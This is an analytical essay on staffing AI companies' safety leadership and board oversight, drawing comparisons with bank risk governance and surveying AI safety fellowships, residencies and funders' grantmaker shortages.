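An AI company could split the work among four people or groups. The table shows what each would do before a model release.

| Role | Work before a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical deputy | Checks the experiments and tells the head of safety which results are unreliable | Works for the people whose decision the board is reviewing |
| Board adviser | Reads the full reports and suggests questions to directors | Has no vote and depends on the company for access |
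| Outside evaluators | Run their own tests of the model and its safeguards | See only what the company lets them see, often at short notice |
| Director who can question them | Compares their answers and votes | Works part time and may miss what everyone else has left out |

Suppose a company reports that its model failed to break into a well-protected computer. The deputy would check whether the model had enough time and the right tools. The outside evaluators would try a different target. The adviser would tell the directors that a failure under a short time limit proves little, and a director could then ask what happened when the testers allowed more time. No one person would have to design the test, judge the result, explain it and vote on it.

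Some evidence suggests that expertise in one part of a bank can make up for its absence in another. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with fewer experienced directors tended to have stronger internal risk controls, and concluded that the two were substitutes. This shows that banks used one in place of the other, but not that both worked equally well.

A director may not need to be a technical expert to ask useful questions. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023) reports that banks with lawyers on their boards took more risk in normal times and less in a crisis, and were worth more. It credits the lawyers with questioning opposing views and making information from several experts easier for other directors to use. This is close to the part of a safety leader's job that involves explaining research to the board. But the link with value could also run the other way, because more valuable banks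 may find it easier to recruit lawyers.

Good procedures can also help boards manage risk. *Risk governance* found better performance and lower tail risk at US banks whose boards had adopted risk-appetite practices, which set out in advance how much risk the bank will accept. An AI company's safety framework has a similar purpose. Directors who have already agreed on a limit have less to decide when a launch date is close.

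Dividing the job would also make it much easier to fill. If the technical deputy needs no board experience, all 150 senior researchers in the earlier illustration are possible candidates. With 30% of them available, the company could choose from 45 people instead of 4 or 5.

### What a director loses by relying on others

The main objection is that directors who can't judge the evidence have to trust whoever presents it. When they ask whether a safeguard works, they can't tell whether the answer is complete. If two experts disagree, the directors may side with the more confident one, and if the experts all make the same mistake, nobody in the room will notice.

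Each person who passes on a warning can weaken it. Suppose a warning goes from an evaluator to a technical deputy, then to the head of safety, and then to the board. If each of the three steps preserves it 90% of the time, it reaches the board intact about 73% of the time. Someone who both did the research and explained it to the board would remove some of those steps.

A second route to the board can more than make up for this. If the evaluator can also speak directly to a director, and this works 70% of the time, the warning is lost only when both routes fail, about 8% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes failures of the two routes are independent. They won't be independent if, for example, the evaluator and the deputy rely on the same flawed data from the company. Dividing the job therefore works best when the outside evaluators can run their own tests and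 don't need management's permission to speak to the board.

Formal risk oversight does not always prevent large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). The bank was large enough to hire almost any expert it wanted, so a shortage of experts is unlikely to explain the loss.

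The objection is strongest against boards with no technical director. One director who can read an evaluation and recognise a weak test makes it much harder for management to mislead the others, even by accident. That director doesn't have to run a safety department or have years of board experience, because colleagues can supply the knowledge of law, finance and procedure. OpenAI's safety committee already works roughly this way. The director needs enough time to read the evidence, which part-time directors often lack.

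### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Older industries have standards that a non-expert can use. A bank director in 2006 could compare the bank's main capital ratio with the regulatory minimum of 4%. Directors of an AI company have no equivalent number for alignment, and the company usually chooses the thresholds in its own safety framework. A director who can't judge the research therefore has fewer outside standards to rely on than a bank director who can't value a derivative.

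Settled standards can mislead directors too. All 372 banks in Aebi and colleagues' sample exceeded the minimum capital ratio in 2006, with an average of 11.3%, but their shares lost an average of 38% in the crisis. A board that trusts a passing score on an AI evaluation could make the same mistake. Because AI lacks settled standards, directors might at least ask more questions.

Hospitals, aircraft makers and banks can also recruit from established professions. A hospital board can rely on a medical degree and a licence as evidence that a candidate has basic medical knowledge, even if they are little evidence of leadership ability. An AI company has to judge each candidate's research for itself, and a board without a researcher may not be able to do so. This makes it harder to find a good technical deputy, as well as a person with both skills.

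Employer demand can make a profession grow quickly, but the number of people with the job title can grow faster than the number with the expertise. Ellul and Yerramilli count the share of large US banks with a chief risk officer or equivalent as rising from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that this count includes chief credit, lending and compliance officers with company-wide responsibilities. So many banks had given somebody responsibility for risk before the crisis without necessarily finding a person who could recognise the danger in mortgage securities.

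Leaders in AI also get much less feedback. Hospitals count how many patients die within 30 days, and investors reprice a bank's shares every trading day. Researchers can use such records to compare hundreds of leaders, though they still disagree about what the results mean. The disasters that AI safety leaders most want to prevent have not happened, so a careful leader may have the same record as a lucky one.

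Finally, mistakes in banking and AI harm different people. Bank shareholders lost money in 2008 and had some reason to want better risk management afterwards, though governments protected depositors and rescued some banks. A severe AI accident could mostly harm people who own no shares in the company and never used its products. Much of the banking research measures performance by share returns, which would be a poor way to judge an AI company's safety leader.

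## What companies and funders have done to widen the pool

A company that splits the safety leader's job still needs senior researchers and people who can explain research to directors. But companies and funders have put most of their effort into training junior researchers. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, counted more than 20 research fellowships (paid, fixed-term placements under a mentor) and expected them to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They counted about seven fellowships for all other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in total.

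### Fellowships for new researchers

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor. More than 630 researchers had taken part by August 2026, and MATS (2026) credits them with over 215 papers. For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 programmes. The cost has probably risen since. MATS (2026) is offering winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and, for technical projects, up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who used the whole computing budget for 12 weeks would spend about $43,000 on computing alone.

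Other organisers use the same basic design. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lasts five months, and Anthropic's programme lasts four. SPAR, which Kairos runs, is remote and part-time, so it can take many more people. Pivotal is a smaller fellowship for research and policy. The figures below are the organisers' own.

| Programme | Scale and terms | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 126 offers from 2,203 applications, summer 2026 | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety; 10% founded an organisation or team |
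| Astra | $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 80% of the first cohort work full time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 fellows since early 2025; about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 65% published their work; over 35% joined Anthropic |
| SPAR | Over 500 places for 6,000 applicants in the latest round | About 80 people found full-time AI safety jobs after any Kairos programme |
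| Pivotal | 129 alumni from seven cohorts; accepts about 3% | Alumni work at companies, institutes and nonprofits; a handful founded organisations |

Anthropic used to report that over 80% of the first cohort of its fellows programme had produced papers and more than 40% had joined the company. The programme has since grown, and the current figures, which include later cohorts, are over 65% and over 35%. Recent fellows have had less time to publish or find a job, so the fall doesn't show that the training got worse.

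OpenAI began a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September 2026, due to run until February 2027. Constellation lists Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn, among the mentors taking part through OpenAI's programme.

### How many fellows stay in the field

The total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows is plausible, but it combines very different programmes. SPAR appears to run two rounds a year, and two rounds of 500 would make up 40 to 50% of the total. A part-time remote project provides much less training than three months in an office with a mentor. The total also counts some people more than once. Among 647 participants across nine of the more advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other.

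The 80% figure for MATS alumni who stay in AI safety covers only those who took part before 2025. One researcher who looked up alumni of several fellowships got a similar result, but he relied partly on AI tools and did not formally define AI safety work.

The 80% won't hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026, because that would mean 1,600 to 2,000 people entering a field of about 1,500 in one year. At the 20 to 40% growth rates estimated earlier, the field has room for 300 to 600 more people a year, plus replacements for those who leave. Even if the field already has 3,000 people, 40% growth would make room for only 1,200 more. Many of this year's fellows will therefore have to wait, do another fellowship or work on something else.

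The 80% figure doesn't measure how much difference MATS made, since some alumni would have entered the field anyway. It also counts team leaders and the people who run experiments for them equally. None of the organisers reports how many former fellows have briefed a board.

MATS (2026) reports on a survey that 123 alumni of its fellowship answered in 2025, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping employers find and trust good people. This is useful when employers rely on personal references, but it adds fewer new researchers than the number of graduates suggests.

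The selection process also favours research skill over the skills a safety leader needs with directors. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people MATS made offers to had chosen its empirical research track. MATS used language models to score applicants for that track, weighting research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. MATS (2026) also found that mentors who evaluate dangerous capabilities tended to rank applicants with better soft skills slightly lower, other things being equal, while mentors working on AI control and oversight had the opposite preference. These comparisons cover small groups, but the first finding is relevant because capability evaluations are among the results a safety leader most often has to explain to a board.

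MATS can't reliably predict which applicants will do well even at research. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but did not predict how mentors later rated them. Choosing junior applicants for their ability to advise a board in ten years would be even harder.

Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the acceptance rate at roughly 80%. The extension gives employers longer to watch a candidate, but it also takes more of mentors' already scarce time.

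### Places for experienced researchers

In August 2026 MATS announced a residency for people who already have a substantial body of work. MATS will accept up to 30 people a year, for stays of 6 to 24 months, and plans to make its first offers in late December. The residency's Bridge track is for experienced researchers from neighbouring fields, such as machine-learning professors who want to spend a sabbatical on AI safety.

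This could add people with both skills much faster than a fellowship for beginners. A professor who has run a large laboratory and advised companies might only need to learn safety research. But Bridge is also open to MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier company, and giving them places doesn't bring anyone new into the field.

MATS says many of its strongest candidates did their best work in confidential or unpublished projects. If it consistently gives candidates credit for such work, the residency could also help people return to research after board work, which leaves them with little to publish.

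Constellation also has a residency, a year-long salaried post for self-directed work, described in its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. For the strategy and governance stream of Astra, Constellation also considers professionals with several years in the field, who can work on a neglected problem without a mentor. These posts give senior people time to think, but they don't usually involve running a department or answering to directors, so they strengthen research skills more than the ability to work with company boards.

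### Managers and founders

Kairos and Constellation argue that AI safety now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. In June 2026 they started the Generator Residency, an 11-week programme in Berkeley in which generalists run their own projects or assist a senior leader. They had planned for 15 to 30 residents and took 27. Before it began, they estimated that existing programmes led to only 5 to 10 field-building generalists being hired each year.

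The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of finishing, so the main result won't be known until August 2027. In a job advertisement, Kairos already calls the first cohort successful. Both organisations have a stake in the claim that generalists are scarce, because they run the programme that trains them.

Some of the projects could ease the shortage of supervisors. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, new managers in AI safety typically get no training. One resident, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten managers about their difficulties, wrote a curriculum and began testing it in workshops. Better managers would let senior researchers spend more time on scientific judgement. Two other residents worked as chiefs of staff, and one of them helped search for a chief executive, which is closer to a board's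 work than most junior jobs are.

Another resident is building Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have applied to AI safety jobs or programmes and agreed to be listed. It addresses a fault in hiring rather than a lack of skill, since other organisations may never hear of a strong applicant whom one has rejected. The database could help employers rely less on personal contacts if they use it to find people they don't know, and not just to look up those their friends recommend.

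Halcyon Futures, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab support people who want to start organisations. MATS launched a Founding and Field-Building track with its autumn cohort (MATS, 2026), and Kairos plans to open an incubator for founders of non-technical projects in early 2027 (Kairos, 2026). There seem to be no public figures on how many organisations from the existing programmes have survived.

MATS reports that 10% of its early alumni founded an organisation or a team. They are probably the former fellows most likely to learn both skills, because founders can stay in research while reporting to a board, but those who founded teams inside larger organisations may never meet a director. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His statement is stronger evidence that MATS made a difference than a job title is, though it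 comes from a testimonial in a request for donations.

Expansion also draws on the limited supply of experienced managers. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 later in the year. It then advertised ten jobs, five of them for heads of programmes or teams, at base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Research organisations want some of the same people as directors of operations.

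### Mid-career professionals and officials

Successif and High Impact Professionals advise experienced people who want to move into work they consider more important, including AI safety. They have attracted much less money than research training. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $251,110 to High Impact Professionals and $2,344,072 to ERA for research fellowships. Career advice costs less per person than a fellowship, so the grant sizes don't show how useful the funder considers each. But advice can't give people a track record in AI safety, which many experienced applicants lack.

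Short events are another route into the field. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, two of the Generator residents, held a free three-day workshop in September for mid-career and senior professionals from fields such as law, finance, cybersecurity and government. Kairos is also planning mid-career workshops. Another resident arranged for 40 of the world's best competitive debaters to spend a weekend in August learning about AI safety. The debaters can presumably explain an argument clearly under pressure, but a director may ask follow-up questions that take years of technical experience to answer.

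Policy fellowships provide the government experience that employers say is missing. Horizon and TechCongress place people in Washington, where they can learn how officials and members of Congress make decisions. Training for Good runs a technology policy fellowship in the European Union. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it $461,069 for the fellowship, including operating costs.

Some of these programmes attract very senior people. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the think tank IAPS, lists Yvette Bourcicot as a senior fellow. She led teams that made personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians, and she helped write an early Defense Department framework for AI-enabled weapons. She has far more experience of large institutions than most alignment researchers, but a policy fellowship won't train her to do alignment research. The same is true of most people who enter this way,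 so these programmes mainly help companies and governments that divide the job between different people.

The Longitude DC Intensive gives 15 technical AI safety professionals an eight-day introduction to US policy, including time to meet people in Washington. That is long enough for participants to find out whether they like policy work, but not to learn how to do it.

### Training for board work

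No AI safety programme appears to train researchers to work with company boards. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships into technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work (including operations and communications), with no track for board work. None of the fellowships described above advertises it either. The programmes in the grid were found using Claude, and a small one may be missing.

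A researcher could take an ordinary course for company directors, which would cover legal duties, accounts and procedure. They would still need practice explaining to directors why a model that scored 63% on a biology test might be capable of 90%, and what the board should do about it.

The gap may exist partly because so few posts need the skill. With the 15 posts counted earlier, companies and public bodies would have 5 to 12 vacancies a year, depending on how long people stay. A class the size of Generator's would be two to five times too large for that many openings. It makes more sense to add board work to something researchers already do. Mentors could have fellows present a published system card to a few retired directors, who would then have to vote on whether to release the model. The fellows would quickly learn which of their explanations were useful.

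### Hiring and promotion at the companies

Companies have mainly promoted their own staff and hired from each other. These moves increase the number of people with both skills only if the new job teaches people the skill they lacked.

| Move | Effect on the number of people with both skills |
|---|---|
| A company hires a rival's experienced head of safety | None at first |
| A company promotes a researcher to a post that involves briefing directors | One more, after some practice |
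| A board appoints a researcher who has never been a director | One more, after some practice |
| A company teaches safety research to an executive who knows boards | One more, if researchers come to respect their judgement |
| A government institute hires a company's researcher | None at first, but the researcher learns how officials decide |
| A fellowship trains a newcomer | None for several years |

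Hiring from a rival can enlarge the pool if the rival fills the vacancy by promoting someone. Suppose Anthropic loses a safety executive to OpenAI and promotes a deputy, who then briefs directors for the first time. After a year or two, two people can do the work. If Anthropic instead hires a replacement from Google DeepMind, the vacancy moves to DeepMind. OpenAI's recruitment of Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic may also have enlarged the pool, by giving him senior experience he didn't have before.

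Promoting a researcher to an executive role teaches them new skills without taking anyone from another company, but the laboratory loses some of their research. The new executive gains no board experience if they send reports upward and never meet the directors.

Company fellowships enlarge the field by bringing in people from outside it. Anthropic accepts fellows without a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But it hires over a third of its fellows. Some of the rest go to nonprofits and governments, which may have to compete with company salaries to recruit them.

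Secondments could let safety staff gain experience elsewhere without resigning. A company researcher might spend six months at a government institute, or an official might spend six months watching a company prepare a release. Conflicts of interest would limit what each could see. It isn't clear how often frontier companies second their safety staff.

Employers suggested to MATS that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, could host governance fellows so they could learn how organisations with different interests reach agreement. A senior researcher could learn the same thing there, which might help them find a position that a divided board would accept. But this would only partly prepare them for a safety committee, because meetings between companies give no practice in overruling a chief executive.

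### Why funders are short of senior staff

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money. It made $40 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For 2026, it planned to allocate about $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

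Staff time, rather than money, is the main thing preventing the funder Coefficient Giving from doing more, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funder says it particularly wants experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes. It extended its application deadline from 17 to 24 May because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

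A commenter asked why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, answered that the job needed "relatively senior" people focused on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Hazell took his own first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school, so the requirement can't be absolute. Junior staff can investigate grants, but someone still has to manage them and decide what kinds of work to fund.

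The shortage of grantmakers isn't obvious from headcount, since 30 to 60 grantmakers for a field of 1,500 people is one for every 25 to 50. But most people in the field already have jobs, many of them at companies. It would be more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could start useful work if they got a grant, but nobody seems to have counted those people.

A shortage of senior grantmakers can also affect what a funder supports. It takes less staff time to make one large grant to an established organisation than 50 small ones to new projects. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos will decide how to divide it among university groups, workshops, SPAR and new ventures. That is a sensible use of a grantmaker's time if Kairos chooses well. A scheme to prepare 15 senior researchers for board work would cost far less, but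 somebody would first have to design it, find someone to run it and persuade companies to take part.

Coefficient Giving has begun to look for founders instead of only waiting for proposals. Its Project Tailwind seeks people to build institutions for unsolved safety problems that the funder says "no one owns". Board training would fit that description, although there is no sign that Coefficient Giving has it in mind.

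A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker has less time to do research or run safety at a company, though the loss may be temporary. Grantmakers judge technical proposals and recommend how to spend large sums, often on incomplete evidence, which is fairly good practice for briefing directors. Funders could become a source of candidates with both skills if some of their staff later moved to companies.

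### How long a 2026 fellow would need

Kairos believes that people now have an impact much sooner after training than they used to. It once estimated that this took one to three years for its most promising participants, and now estimates five to nine months. The newer estimate applies to roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of student organisers in another programme. It measures how soon they begin useful work, which can happen long before they are ready to run a safety department.

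The time a fellow needs to become a dual-skilled candidate is roughly:

**years needed = time to a first job + years to become a senior researcher + years of board-level work − years when the last two overlap**

The table uses three sets of assumptions. In the fast case, the fellow becomes senior after four years, the amount of AI safety experience OpenAI asks of a technical lead, and starts briefing directors well before then. In the slow case, the fellow needs a second fellowship, takes eight years to become senior and gets no board experience until then.

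| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship and search for a first job | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Becoming a senior researcher | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Board-level work | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Overlap | −1.5 years | −1 year | 0 |
| **Total** | **5 years** | **9 years** | **15 years** |
| **Ready in about** | **2031** | **2035** | **2041** |

If AI takes over AI research as soon as Paul Christiano thinks possible, even the fast case may be too slow for the most important decisions. AI tools might shorten the time it takes to learn research, but they can't give a junior researcher three years of dealing with the same directors. They may even lengthen the wait if companies hire fewer juniors because AI does their work.

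The number who get that far will probably be small. Suppose the field grows by 30% and 450 of this year's fellows enter it. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that 10% of them become senior researchers and 10% of those also get board-level experience. The 2026 class would then eventually supply 4 or 5 people with both skills, of whom only one or two would be willing and free of conflicts at any given time. If the two kinds of experience tend to go together, with k at 3, the class would supply 13 or 14, which is still less than 1% of the people who took a fellowship.

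Giving board experience to people who are already senior would be faster. If 15 of the field's 150 or so senior researchers spent two or three years part time presenting their own findings to directors, they could be ready by 2029. That would be three times as many people as the 2026 class would supply at k = 1, and they would be ready about six years earlier than in the middle case. At $200,000 each, the scheme would cost $3 million, or 6% of the Kairos grant. The difficulty would be access, because a board that discusses unreleased models has good reasons to keep trainees out. A company could avoid this by starting with researchers it already employs.
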